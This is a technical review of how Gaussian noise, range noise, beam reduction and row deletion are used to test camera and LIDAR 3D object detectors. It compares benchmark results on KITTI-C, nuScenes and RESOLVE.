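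*RawVLA* (2026) extends the approach to robots. It tests six vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, on two sets of simulated manipulation tasks. It raises the physical sensor noise in steps and reports the effect of that noise separately from the effects of exposure, white point, colour, tone curve and bit depth. Varying these one at a time shows whether a robot fails because of the noise or because of the way the camera renders a dark scene. Adding Gaussian noise to the finished image cannot separate these two causes.

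A program that adds realistic noise must account for the noise already in the starting image. Suppose a raw photograph has variance *ax* + *b* at signal *x*, and every value is divided by four to imitate a darker scene. The variance falls to (*ax* + *b*)/16, but a real sensor at that light level would have variance *ax*/4 + *b*. The program has to add the difference, 3*ax*/16 + 15*b*/16. Without it, if read noise is negligible, the noise in the darkened photograph has only half the standard deviation it should, and a model would be trained or tested on unrealistically clean images of dark scenes. *Rawgment* (2022), a method for training recognition models on altered raw images, accounts for existing noise in this way. It uses a Gaussian instead of a more expressive noise model because the sum of two independent Gaussian errors is also Gaussian, which simplifies the calculation. The work on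 smart glasses uses the same subtraction to convert images from one camera to another, provided the second camera is noisier.

Adding plain Gaussian noise to finished images is still common. It needs no camera model or raw data, which KITTI's standard images do not supply, and anyone can reproduce it from one number. The 2026 study of vision-language models uses it and reasonably describes its tests as controlled corruptions that do not simulate the full range of real conditions.

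### Why independent noise hurts networks

The first layers of an image network respond to small patterns, such as an edge between adjacent pixels. The simplest edge detector subtracts one pixel from its neighbour. If both carry independent noise, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.4 sigma. At severity 3 that is 65 levels, so an edge must be stronger than that to exceed the typical error. At sigma 191 without clipping it is 270, more than the largest difference an image can contain. Clipping lowers it to about 147 in a mid-grey area, but also reduces the average step between black and white to 119, so the detector still reports edges everywhere.

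Larger shapes survive much better, because averaging over *n* pixels divides the standard deviation of independent noise by √*n*. If a car and the road behind it are grey surfaces 50 levels apart, then at Kim and Ghosh's setting with clipping, the averages of a 16 by 16 pixel patch on each still differ by about 25 levels, with an error of about 9. The car is therefore still visible to any method that averages over its body. Its outline, lights and wheels are much harder to recover, and a distant pedestrian may cover too few pixels for averaging to help.

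Training only on clean images does little to make a network average over such wide areas, because fine detail is reliable in those images. Rusak and colleagues cite experiments in which classifiers relied more on texture than on shape, and in which networks' accuracy fell much faster than humans' as distortions grew. Reliance on texture is a plausible explanation for the damage from noise, since independent noise overwrites texture first, but the noise experiments do not isolate its effect.

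Rusak and colleagues also measured how much noise a classifier tolerates. For each test image, they drew a random Gaussian pattern and scaled up its amplitude until the network misclassified the image. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the median length of the noise vector over all the values in the image was 39.0 at failure. For a 224 by 224 image, this corresponds to a sigma of about 0.1, or 26 pixel values, which is between the two mildest levels of ImageNet-C.

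They then trained a small network to search for the most harmful noise that still draws each pixel's value independently from the same distribution. The classifier failed at a noise size of 16.2, less than half the size at which it failed under Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise is therefore far from the worst independent noise at a given strength, and a good score under it does not show that a classifier can handle other kinds.

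### Training on noise

Training on noisy images is an obvious remedy, but for some years the results were discouraging. One earlier study found that networks trained on particular corruptions did not generalise to others, and another found only a slight benefit. Rusak and colleagues got a much better result by tuning sigma. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on clean images, using batches that were half clean and half noisy. Training from scratch on the same mix worked less well.

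The best sigma was about 0.5, or 127 on the 0–255 pixel scale, which is stronger than any of the five Gaussian noise levels in ImageNet-C. A single value was enough, although drawing sigma at random from those five levels helped more against the benchmark's Gaussian noise and less against corruptions other than noise. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.1 to 75.9 percent.

The scores on corrupted images need caution, as they do whenever a network trains on corruptions that are also in the test. Average accuracy over all fifteen corruption types rose from 39.2 to 49.4 percent, but three of the types are noise, and one of those is Gaussian. Rusak and colleagues therefore also report the average over the other twelve types, which rose from 42.3 to 47.1 percent. This gain is about half as large, and it is the evidence that noise training also helps with corruptions the network has not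 seen.

The gain also varies by type of corruption. Accuracy rose from 45 to 55 percent on pixelated images, from 53 to 62 on JPEG-compressed images, and from 27 to 38 on images with frosted-glass blur. It fell from 46 to 44 on fog and stayed at 39 on reduced contrast. Accuracy improved most on corruptions that destroy fine detail, as noise does, whereas fog and low contrast change the picture over large areas. Training a driving system on Gaussian noise will probably not help it in fog.

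Rusak and colleagues then trained the classifier and the noise-searching network against each other, so that the classifier kept training on the noise that currently degraded its performance most. Its tolerance for Gaussian noise rose from 39.0 to 136.7, compared with 74.8 with ordinary Gaussian training. Accuracy on the twelve other corruptions rose only from 47.1 to 47.7 percent, so the benefit was mostly limited to noise. When they allowed the generated noise to be correlated within patches of three by three pixels, accuracy on snow images improved from 36 to 39 percent, which they attribute to such noise resembling snow.

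Training against adversarial perturbations worked much worse. A ResNet-50 trained this way scored 29.1 percent on ImageNet-C, ten percentage points below the ordinary network, and its accuracy in fog fell from 45.8 to 5.8 percent.

Later methods have overtaken noise training on the benchmark as a whole. Hendrycks and Dietterich keep a list of results with the dataset, measured by mean corruption error. This metric divides a network's errors by those of the AlexNet classifier and averages over the fifteen corruption types, so lower is better. Rusak and colleagues' method with correlated noise scores 63 percent, and the best later entry for the same ResNet-50 architecture scores 53.6 percent.

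## Adding Gaussian noise to LIDAR points

A program can corrupt a point cloud in much the same way as an image, by adding a random number to each of a point's three coordinates:

$$(\tilde{x}_i,\ \tilde{y}_i,\ \tilde{z}_i) = (x_i + \varepsilon_{i,1},\ \ y_i + \varepsilon_{i,2},\ \ z_i + \varepsilon_{i,3}), \qquad \varepsilon_{i,k} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Each draw is independent, so neighbouring points move in unrelated directions. The number of points stays the same, and the usual version leaves reflectance unchanged. Coordinates have no upper or lower limit, so they need no clipping. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so it makes no difference whether the program adds it before or after rotating the points into the camera's frame.

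Kim and Ghosh set sigma to 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.15. They state no unit, but KITTI stores coordinates in metres, so this is almost certainly 15 centimetres. Together, the errors in the three coordinates move a point by about 1.6 sigma on average, or 24 centimetres, which is about 15 percent of the width of a car.

### How a LIDAR errs

A LIDAR measures distance by timing its laser pulses, so a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. The direction of the pulse comes from the mounting angle of the laser and the rotation of the scanner, which are usually known much more precisely. Most of the random error in a point's position therefore lies along the line of sight.

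Geiger and colleagues list a distance accuracy of 2 centimetres for the 64-beam Velodyne scanner on the KITTI car. If that figure is one standard deviation, Kim and Ghosh's noise is 7.5 times as large along the beam. Their noise is equally large in the two directions perpendicular to the beam, where a real scanner's errors are far smaller.

KITTI's clean points already contain the scanner's own error, taken here as 2 centimetres along the beam. The variances of independent errors add, so adding 15 centimetres of noise gives a total of 15.1, and the scanner's error hardly matters. It matters more in mild tests, where adding 2 centimetres of noise gives a total of 2.8, only about 40 percent more than before.

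A more faithful model perturbs the quantities that the scanner measures. The program first converts each point to a range *r*, a horizontal angle θ and a vertical angle φ. It then adds noise to each and converts back:

$$\tilde{r} = r + \varepsilon_r, \qquad \tilde{\theta} = \theta + \varepsilon_\theta, \qquad \tilde{\varphi} = \varphi + \varepsilon_\varphi$$

$$\tilde{x} = \tilde{r}\cos\tilde{\varphi}\cos\tilde{\theta}, \qquad \tilde{y} = \tilde{r}\cos\tilde{\varphi}\sin\tilde{\theta}, \qquad \tilde{z} = \tilde{r}\sin\tilde{\varphi}$$

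Each of the three errors has its own sigma. An angular error moves a point sideways by roughly the range times the angle in radians, so the same error moves it ten times as far at 50 metres as at 5. Noise with a fixed sigma in x, y and z, by contrast, corresponds to a larger angular error at short range. A sideways shift of 15 centimetres is an angular error of 1.7 degrees at 5 metres, four times the spacing between beams, but only 0.17 degrees at 50 metres.

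*Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* uses a simpler version that perturbs only the range, and lists strong light, limited ranging accuracy and sensor vibration as possible causes. It adds noise in x, y and z only to points on labelled objects, to imitate dark paint and rough surfaces. This object-level noise is harder to justify physically, because a dark or rough surface still returns the pulse along the direction the laser fired.

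### What noise in x, y and z does to the scan

Noise added only to the range moves each point along its own laser ray, so from the scanner's viewpoint, points from one beam still form a clean ring and the outlines of objects stay sharp. Noise in x, y and z moves points off their rays, so it can put a point in a direction the scanner never fired.

KITTI's beams are about 0.4 degrees apart, so on an upright surface the rings are 7 centimetres apart at 10 metres and 15 centimetres apart at 20. Within roughly 20 metres, Kim and Ghosh's vertical noise is therefore larger than the gap between rings. When two points on neighbouring rings are directly above one another, the noise reverses their order 36 percent of the time at 10 metres, 24 percent at 20 metres and 4 percent at 50. The noise also disrupts the pattern within each ring, which has roughly 1,900 points spaced about 7 centimetres apart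 at 20 metres, or half the noise's standard deviation.

The difference between range noise and noise in x, y and z is clearest on the road surface. The KITTI scanner sits about 1.7 metres above the ground, so a ray that reaches the road 20 metres away is almost horizontal. Range noise with a sigma of 15 centimetres mostly moves the point along the road and changes its height by about 1.3 centimetres. Noise with the same sigma in x, y and z changes the height by 15 centimetres, about the height of a kerb, and turns the flat road into a thick layer of scattered points. No ranging fault would produce this layer, yet it makes detection much harder for a detector that separates objects from ground partly by height.

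Real scanners also make errors that neither model covers. When a pulse hits the edge of a car, part of it reflects off the car and part off whatever is behind it, and the scanner may report a distance in between. These errors lie along the ray, but they can be metres long and cluster at the edges of objects.

### Independent errors and shared errors

Independent noise averages out over many points, as it does over a patch of pixels. If 100 points on the back of a car each have an independent error of 15 centimetres, their average has an error of 1.5 centimetres. If a detector misplaced a car's box by 1.5 centimetres on all three axes, the box would still have an intersection over union of 0.96 with the true one.

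Averaging does not reduce an error that all the points share. If all 100 points move 15 centimetres in the same direction, so does their average. If a box 3.9 metres long, 1.6 wide and 1.56 high shifts by 15 centimetres on each axis, the original and shifted boxes share 7.67 cubic metres (3.75 × 1.45 × 1.41) and together cover 11.80. Their overlap is 0.65, below KITTI's threshold of 0.7 for cars, so the output of a detector that followed the points perfectly would count as a miss. The footprints still overlap by 0.77, so the same box would pass in the bird's-eye view.

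If each point carries both a shared error with standard deviation $\sigma_b$ and an independent one with standard deviation σ, the average of *n* points has variance

$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With 56 points, a shared error of 2 centimetres affects the average as much as independent noise of 15 centimetres on each point. Averaging helps less for distant objects because they return fewer points. A car 50 metres away that faces directly away from the scanner returns about 40 points, but the same independent noise still causes an error of only 2.4 centimetres in the average.

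A detector may not average the points, however. If 100 noisy points lie along each side of a car and a method draws the box around the outermost points, each side moves outwards by about 2.5 sigma, or 38 centimetres. The box becomes 2.35 metres wide, and its overlap with the true box falls to 0.68 even if the other two dimensions are exactly right. How much independent noise degrades detection therefore depends on how well the network has learned to combine information from many points.

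Dong and colleagues tested both kinds of error on the nuScenes dataset. The car moves while its LIDAR scans, so software uses the car's recorded position and heading to line the points up. Adding small random errors to that recorded pose displaces many points together, and it lowered the mean AP of CenterPoint, a LIDAR-only detector, from 59.28 to 11.02. Adding independent noise to every point lowered it only to 45.79.

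The gap exaggerates the effect of sharing, because the pose errors also move points much farther than the independent noise does. The pose errors include noise of 0.02 to 0.10 on the entries of a rotation matrix, which can move a point 30 metres away by 0.6 to 3 metres. The independent noise has a sigma of at most 10 centimetres.

### Strengths and variants

The five severity levels of KITTI-C add noise with a standard deviation of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 centimetres to every coordinate of every point. Kim and Ghosh's noise is 1.5 times as strong as the most severe KITTI-C level. The weakest level is about equal to the scanner's rated error, though it acts in all three directions.

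Some point cloud benchmarks measure noise relative to object size instead of in metres. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (2022), which tests classifiers on single isolated objects, calls coordinate noise "jitter" and sets sigma from 0.01 to 0.05. It scales each object to fit a sphere of radius 1, so sigma is a fraction of the object's size. This range would correspond to roughly 2 to 11 centimetres for a car and a millimetre or two for a coffee mug.

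*Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* tested eight LIDAR-only detectors on the KITTI validation frames, adding either range noise or noise in x, y and z. The table gives the average loss of AP for cars, in points, where AP is the mean over the easy, moderate and hard classes.

| Severity | Range noise on all points: sigma | AP lost | x, y, z noise on object points only: sigma | AP lost |
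|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 cm | 1.65 | 2 cm | 1.54 |
| 2 | 6 cm | 4.36 | 3 cm | 4.26 |
| 3 | 8 cm | 8.81 | 4 cm | 9.09 |
| 4 | 10 cm | 13.67 | 5 cm | 17.54 |
| 5 | 12 cm | 19.74 | 6 cm | 29.66 |

At a sigma of 6 centimetres, range noise lowers the score by 4 points, while noise in x, y and z lowers it by 30. Part of the difference is that the second kind acts on three axes, so its root-mean-square displacement is 10.4 centimetres. But range noise of 10 centimetres still lowers the score by less than half as much as the x, y and z noise, even though it covers the whole scene, which ought to make it the harsher test. Sideways movement therefore seems to do more harm per centimetre, which is consistent with range noise keeping the scan pattern intact.

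In both columns, the loss grows faster than sigma. Doubling the range noise from 6 to 12 centimetres multiplies the loss by 4.5, and doubling the other kind of noise from 3 to 6 centimetres multiplies it by 7. An average over five levels therefore depends heavily on the sigma chosen for the highest level.

Some tests use uniform noise, drawing each error evenly from an interval between −*a* and +*a*, which gives a standard deviation of *a*/√3. In *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, uniform range noise of up to 20 centimetres (standard deviation 11.5) lowered detector scores by 18.22 points, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 12 centimetres lowered them by 19.74. Uniform noise of up to 12 centimetres (standard deviation 6.9) lowered them by 6.27 points, which falls between the Gaussian results for 6 and 8 centimetres. The loss evidently depends on the size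 of the errors and hardly at all on the shape of their distribution, at least for distributions without long tails.

This helps explain why uniform noise looks so mild in KITTI-C. The five levels of uniform noise use the same numbers as the Gaussian ones, from 2 to 10 centimetres. If these are the limits of the interval, the uniform noise is about 40 percent weaker at every level.

Impulse noise moves only a fraction of the points, from one in thirty to one in ten. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* moves each chosen point by exactly 20 centimetres along its ray. The average loss was only 2.46 points, presumably because at least nine tenths of the LIDAR points remained correct.

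*Noise inside object boxes.* The program can also restrict the noise to points inside the labelled boxes. This distorts only the objects' shapes, but it needs the labels and produces a scene that could not exist, with noise on the cars but not on the road. Dong and colleagues found that this noise harmed car detection less than whole-scene noise of the same sigma for all six of their LIDAR-only detectors.

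KITTI-C imitates strong sunlight by adding Gaussian noise with a sigma of 2 metres to between 1 and 5 percent of the points. It imitates interference from another LIDAR by adding noise with a sigma of 3 metres to between 0.4 and 2 percent. Errors this large scatter isolated points around the scene instead of blurring surfaces, and detectors respond quite differently to the two effects.

### How LIDAR-only detectors fare

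LIDAR-only detectors differ mainly in how they organise the points. A *voxel-based* detector divides space into small boxes (voxels) and summarises the points in each. PointPillars uses full-height columns instead of boxes. A *point-based* detector works on individual points, and a *point-voxel* detector combines both approaches. The table shows Dong and colleagues' KITTI-C scores for cars of moderate difficulty, averaged over the five severities.

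| Detector | Design | Clean | Gaussian, all points | Uniform, all points | Gaussian, inside boxes | Sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | pillars | 78.41 | 74.68 | 77.31 | 76.58 | 62.28 |
| SECOND | voxel | 81.59 | 64.90 | 79.18 | 72.31 | 78.32 |
| Part-A² | voxel | 82.45 | 60.73 | 77.77 | 77.44 | 76.45 |
| PointRCNN | point | 80.57 | 61.20 | 76.39 | 69.82 | 62.78 |
| 3DSSD | point | 80.03 | 59.14 | 74.91 | 75.11 | 26.09 |
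| PV-RCNN | point-voxel | 84.39 | 65.11 | 81.16 | 70.44 | 79.91 |

Gaussian noise lowered the scores of five of the six detectors by 17 to 22 points, but lowered that of PointPillars, which has the lowest clean score, by less than 4. A plausible reason is cell size. On KITTI, SECOND usually uses voxels 5 centimetres square and 10 centimetres high, while PointPillars usually uses pillars 16 centimetres square. With a sigma of 6 centimetres, only about 5 percent of points stay in their original voxel, compared with 49 percent that stay in their original pillar. With Kim and Ghosh's sigma of 15 centimetres, the shares are 0.4 and 15 percent. Later layers of the network combine neighbouring cells, so points that change cells still contribute, but the patterns in those cells no longer resemble the ones the network learned.

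The ranking reverses in the sunlight column, where PointPillars loses 16 points and SECOND loses 3. 3DSSD falls to 26.09, perhaps because it samples the LIDAR points, and a common sampling method favours points far from the others, such as the scattered ones. A ranking of detectors by robustness to "LIDAR noise" therefore depends on whether the noise moves every point a little or a few points a long way.

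The advantage of pillars may also be specific to KITTI. On nuScenes, PointPillars lost 30 percent of its clean score under the same range of Gaussian noise, while CenterPoint, which uses voxels, lost 23 percent.

The two benchmarks disagree on whether voxel-based detectors are more robust than point-based ones. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* reports that voxel-based detectors are generally more robust, and suggests that grouping neighbouring points into a cell smooths out their random errors. Its results for noise on object points broadly fit this, with PointRCNN losing 17.62 points and PV-RCNN 20.48, while the six voxel-based detectors lost between 4.72 and 17.05. Dong and colleagues found no clear margin between the two families, and in their table the voxel-based Part-A² lost more to Gaussian noise than either point-based detector. Averaging within a cell also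 cannot help much when the noise is larger than the cell.

A second design choice, the number of detection stages, may matter as much. Two-stage detectors propose rough boxes and then refine them using the points nearby, while one-stage detectors produce their boxes directly. Noise on object points lowered the two-stage detectors' scores by 14.42 points on average and the one-stage detectors' scores by 9.09. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* suggests that poor proposals cause errors in the refinement. Range noise on the whole scene lowered scores by similar amounts, 9.84 points for two-stage detectors and 9.33 for one-stage detectors.

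Most of the failures look like misplaced boxes. Under Gaussian range noise, the share of predicted boxes that had the right class and overlapped a real object, but not by enough to count as correct, rose from 9.8 to 14.5 percent. The share of correct boxes fell only from 43.8 to 42.4 percent. With an overlap threshold of 0.7, a detector can find nearly every car it found before and still lose a good deal of AP.

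Noise lowers detection scores much more for pedestrians than for cars, since a given error is larger relative to a body half a metre wide. On KITTI-C, Gaussian noise cut SECOND's pedestrian score from 51.14 to 24.82, and the scores of PointRCNN and PV-RCNN also fell by more than half. PointPillars dropped less, from 51.41 to 40.00. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* reports the same pattern for range noise, which lowered scores by 36.99 points for pedestrians and 9.65 for cars, averaged over four detectors.

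*Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* tested removing outliers before detection with a standard filter that compares each point's distance to its 50 nearest neighbours. The filter increased the accuracy loss for cars under Gaussian range noise from 9.65 to 12.65 points. Gaussian noise moves every point a little and creates few isolated ones, so the filter removes little of it. The filter also made results worse by 2 to 3 points under most other corruptions, probably because it discarded real measurements, which are sparse on distant cars. Training with extra distortions applied to parts of objects reduced the loss under range noise by 4.8 points for pedestrians but only 0.06 for cars.

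Those experiments date from 2022 and 2023, and newer detectors score much higher on clean data. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) compared two recent detectors with two older ones, PointPillars and CenterPoint, on nuScenes and Waymo, another large driving dataset. They used adversarial attacks instead of random noise. On nuScenes, CenterPoint's AP for cars fell by 65.5 percent under an attack that moved points, 15.1 percent under one that deleted points, and 3.9 percent under one that added points.

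Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that recent detectors are as vulnerable as their predecessors, and that high-capacity voxel-based detectors are more susceptible to shifted coordinates than pillar-based ones. The second finding agrees with the KITTI-C result for PointPillars, but it is weaker support than it seems. They chose the point-moving attack partly because they expected it to be effective against voxel-based models, to balance attacks that favour other designs. They also remark that the detector's structure often filters out the point-by-point noise that older attack methods produce, so an optimised shift is a different test from a random one.

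A deeper problem is that the clean data have already been processed. *Robust 3D Object Detection using Probabilistic Point Clouds from Single-Photon LiDARs* (2025) studies scanners that detect individual photons and shows that widely used 3D object detectors perform worse under physically realistic noise. It points out that common datasets contain little of this noise because processing has removed low-confidence points, such as those from a distant pedestrian in dark clothing. Adding Gaussian noise to such a dataset moves the remaining points but does not restore the removed ones.

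## Downsampling images and point clouds

Unlike noise, downsampling doesn't change the measurements it keeps. In separate tests, Kim and Ghosh kept 16 of the 64 LIDAR beams and deleted three of every four image rows to match. The worse test lowered the 3D AP of one of their detectors by 16 points for cars of moderate difficulty.

Their description doesn't specify which 16 beams remain. The natural reading is every fourth beam, which spreads the loss evenly from the road to the horizon. Keeping 16 neighbouring beams would be a very different test. The top 16 of KITTI's beams run from about 3.2 degrees above the horizontal to 3.2 degrees below it. The scanner sits 1.7 metres above the road, so any car more than about 31 metres away would fall entirely within this band and lose no points. A car 10 metres away would keep only the points on its top 35 centimetres or so.

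Kim and Ghosh also do not state what replaces the deleted rows. If the program sets them to zero, the image keeps its size, but three-pixel black bands separate the surviving rows. On a mid-grey surface, each band creates a step of 128 levels, which is stronger than most real edges. If the program removes the rows entirely, the false edges disappear, but every object shrinks to a quarter of its height. The calibration that links LIDAR points to pixels then fails unless the program rescales it. Copying each surviving row four times avoids both problems.

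### Equal fractions, unequal losses

Both tests remove three quarters of the lines, but the camera starts with far more of them. According to the code of *HR Depth*, a program that estimates distance from single images, KITTI's images have 375 rows and a focal length of 720 pixels. Near the centre of the image, one row spans arctan(1/720), or 0.08 degrees, so the remaining rows are 0.32 degrees apart after downsampling. The LIDAR's beams are about 0.43 degrees apart before downsampling and 1.7 degrees apart after it, so the downsampled image still has finer vertical resolution than the original LIDAR scan.

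The table gives the average number of beams and image rows that cross a car 1.5 metres high, assuming evenly spaced beams and every fourth one kept.

| Distance | Beams, all 64 | Beams, 16 kept | Image rows, all | Image rows, one in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 20 | 5 | 108 | 27 |
| 20 m | 10 | 2.5 | 54 | 13.5 |
| 40 m | 5 | 1.3 | 27 | 6.8 |
| 60 m | 3.4 | 0.8 | 18 | 4.5 |

At 40 metres, five beams hit the car before thinning and one or two hit it afterwards. Beyond about 50 metres, the car can fall between two of the remaining beams and return no points, while several rows of the thinned image still cover it. The program would need to keep only one image row in 21 to space the rows as widely as the 16 beams.

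Kim and Ghosh acknowledge that it is hard to set equal noise levels for different sensors. They argue that this does not affect their aim of training a detector whose accuracy falls about equally whichever sensor fails. That is a fair defence of the training method, but it does not make the two tests equally hard, so a smaller drop in accuracy under row deletion is not evidence that the detector depends less on its camera.

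### Deleting rows, averaging and pixelation

Deleting rows without first smoothing the image causes *aliasing*, in which detail too fine for the new row spacing can reappear as a coarser pattern that was never in the scene. A repeating pattern avoids aliasing only if each repeat is longer than twice the distance between samples, which is eight rows when the program keeps every fourth row.

Consider a shutter whose slats repeat every five rows. The kept rows fall 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 rows from the start, which is 0, 4, 3, 2 and 1 rows into a slat. The cycle takes 20 rows to complete, so the thinned picture shows stripes four times as broad as the real ones. In general, a pattern with *f* cycles per row, sampled every *m* rows, appears at the frequency

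$$f_{\text{false}} = \min_{k}\ \left|\,f - \frac{k}{m}\right|$$

where *k* is any whole number. Here *f* is 1/5 and *m* is 4, so the false frequency is 1/20. If the slats repeat every four rows, each kept row falls on the same part of a slat. The whole shutter then turns uniformly light or dark, depending on the row at which the program starts.

The usual remedy is to average before shrinking, so that each new row is the mean of four old ones. This leaves the false stripes from the five-row shutter with a quarter of their contrast, and a smoother weighting over more rows would reduce it further. Averaging also keeps every horizontal cable that is one row thick, though at a quarter of its contrast. Deleting rows instead would remove such a cable three times in four and otherwise leave it at full contrast.

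*Pixelation* replaces each square block of pixels with its average, so the image keeps its original size. Blocks of four by four pixels leave a sixteenth of the original values, compared with a quarter after row deletion. The back of a car 40 metres away, about 29 pixels wide and 27 high, becomes roughly seven blocks by seven. Averaging limits aliasing, but the borders between blocks add false horizontal and vertical edges.

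Averaging comes closest to imitating a cheaper camera, because a larger pixel collects light over its whole area. Row deletion is more like a readout mode that some cameras use for fast video, in which the sensor skips lines. Both resemble what detectors do to their own input. For example, *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) shrinks every camera image to 256 by 704 pixels before the network processes it. The results of row deletion therefore depend on when it happens, because deleting rows before this step gives the network a blend of the surviving rows, while deleting them afterwards exposes it to the full damage.

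### Ways to thin a point cloud

To remove whole beams, a program has to know which beam produced each point, and many datasets do not record this. *LiDAR Distillation* (2022), a method for adapting detectors to scanners with fewer beams, describes the usual solution. The program calculates each point's vertical angle,

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{z}{\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}}$$

and assigns the point to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced beam angles, which for KITTI run from −23.6 to 3.2 degrees. *LiDAR Distillation* itself groups the points by clustering instead, without assuming even spacing. A test that combines noise with beam reduction should thin the points first, because the program would assign many noisy points near the car to the wrong beam.

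Other kinds of thinning need no beam labels. The table lists five common variants and their effect on the back of a car 40 metres away, which returns about 60 points in five rings of 12.

| Variant | What the program removes | Closest real cause | Points left on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam reduction, 64 to 16 | three of every four rings | a cheaper scanner, in part | about 15, in one or two rings |
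| One missing beam | a single ring | a dead laser | usually 60, but 48 about one time in 13 |
| Random dropping, 75% | points chosen at random from the whole sweep | pulses lost in rain or snow, roughly | about 15, spread over the five rings |
| Object-point dropping, 60% | random points on labelled objects | dark paint | about 24 |
| Local cutout | every point in a small region | dirt on the scanner's cover, or an obstruction | anywhere from none to 60 |

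In this example, beam reduction and random dropping leave the same number of points, but random dropping preserves more information about the car's height. All five rings keep at least one point about 85 percent of the time, so the remaining points still show roughly how tall the car is. After beam reduction, most cars at this distance have only one ring, which has almost no vertical extent. The next ring above or below is 1.2 metres away, while KITTI's overlap threshold allows a vertical error of only about 28 centimetres. The road surface helps little, because if one remaining ring meets the road at 40 metres, the next one inwards meets it at 24 metres. The detector therefore has to rely largely on the height of a typical car.

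*Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection* (2023) reduces the scan to 16, 4 and 1 beams to imitate cheaper sensors, and drops random points at several rates to imitate reflections lost to rain, snow and other conditions. It derives the random seed from each frame's identifier so that the same points are dropped for every detector.

Dropping points at a constant rate is a crude model of weather. The strength of a returning pulse depends on the distance *r*, the reflectivity ρ of the surface and how strongly the air absorbs and scatters light, α:

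$$P(r) \propto \frac{\rho\, e^{-2\alpha r}}{r^2}$$

In clear air, a return from 40 metres is one sixteenth as strong as a return from 10 metres off the same surface, and in fog with α = 0.02 per metre it is about one fifty-third as strong. The scanner registers a point only if the returning pulse exceeds some minimum strength, so fog tends to remove distant dark objects completely and leave nearby bright ones intact, whereas random dropping thins them all equally. Snow can also add false points where pulses bounce off flakes, which no kind of downsampling imitates.

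Benchmarks also label these corruptions inconsistently. *Benchmarking 3D Perception Robustness to Common Corruptions and Sensor Failure* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) groups missing beams with external disturbances, but counts incomplete echoes, where some returns go missing, and a change to a different scanner as internal sensor failures. A dead laser is an internal failure, yet it leaves the same gap in the data as a beam lost for an external reason.

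### How detectors cope with fewer beams

Ding, Kuang and colleagues tested seven fusion detectors on nuScenes with its 32 lidar beams reduced to 16, 8, 4 or 1. They trained every detector on clean data only. The table shows the mean AP of four of the detectors on the validation set.

| Detector | 32 beams | 16 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 67.3 | 51.5 | 49.9 | 39.2 | 4.7 |
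| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 56.9 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 11.3 |
| MetaBEV | 68.6 | 57.6 | 55.9 | 47.1 | 11.3 |
| Ding, Kuang and colleagues | 69.5 | 61.5 | 60.4 | 55.3 | 22.8 |

Their own detector builds on BEVFusion, which converts both sensors' data into a bird's-eye view and merges them. It separates the features that both sensors can supply, such as an object's position and size, from those that only one can. Three sub-networks specialise in damaged LIDAR data, damaged images and damage to both, and a small network weights their outputs. This raised the score by 8 points with four beams and by 11.5 points with one. With one beam, it still scores far below the 53.27 that Song and colleagues' system reached on nuScenes from cameras alone, so it does not simply fall back on its cameras.

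The seven detectors lost between 8 and 17 points going from 32 beams to 16, but only another 1.0 to 1.7 going from 16 to 8. The first drop is more likely to come from the change in ring spacing than from lost information, because any such change may lower the accuracy of a network trained on only one spacing. If lost information were the main cause, the second halving should have lowered scores at least as much as the first, since fewer points remained. The choice of beams may also contribute.

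*RESOLVE* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026), a dataset recorded with real scanners, allows a more direct test of this. The team mounted scanners with 16, 64 and 128 beams on signal poles at two opposite corners of a city intersection and recorded the same traffic with all of them. The detector Voxel Mamba scored 85.7 with 16 beams, 94.9 with 64 and 95.4 with 128 when it was trained and tested on the same kind of scanner. When it was trained on the 128-beam data, its score fell by 4.6 percent on the 64-beam data and by 40 percent on the 16-beam data.

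A detector trained on the 16-beam data scored only about 10 percent below one trained and tested with 128 beams. About a quarter of the 40 percent loss therefore comes from the sparser scan, and the rest from the mismatch between training and test data. A detector trained on 16 beams also lost 40 percent when tested on denser data, even though those data contain more information.

*Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks* (2022) reaches the same conclusion by counting how many points a network needs to detect an object. On high-resolution data, a network trained at high resolution needed 10 fewer points per object on average than one trained at low resolution. On low-resolution data, a network trained at low resolution needed 18 fewer than one trained at high resolution.

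Removing beams from the input of a detector trained only on clean data is a reasonable test of what happens if beams fail during a drive. But it greatly exaggerates the accuracy lost by fitting a cheaper scanner, because a manufacturer that switched scanners would retrain the detector. With retraining, the ten detectors that Ding, Song and colleagues benchmarked gained 7.4 percent on average from 16 to 64 beams and only 1.0 percent from 64 to 128. The gain is larger for small objects. When the number of beams rose from 16 to 64, the score of LION, one of the strongest LIDAR-only detectors, rose from 75.8 to 96.2 on motorcycles but only from 90.2 to 96.3 on cars.

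Cameras made up for some of the missing beams. BEVFusion scored 86.3 with the 16-beam scanner, while TransFusion-L, a LIDAR-only detector with the same type of LIDAR network, scored 86.6 with 64 beams.

Results on both of these datasets probably understate how much beam reduction harms a detector's height estimates. RESOLVE uses the nuScenes scoring rules, which count a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground plane, even if the box is at the wrong height. KITTI's 3D score penalises height errors, and height is the dimension that widely spaced rings measure least accurately.

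### Thinned scans and real low-beam scanners

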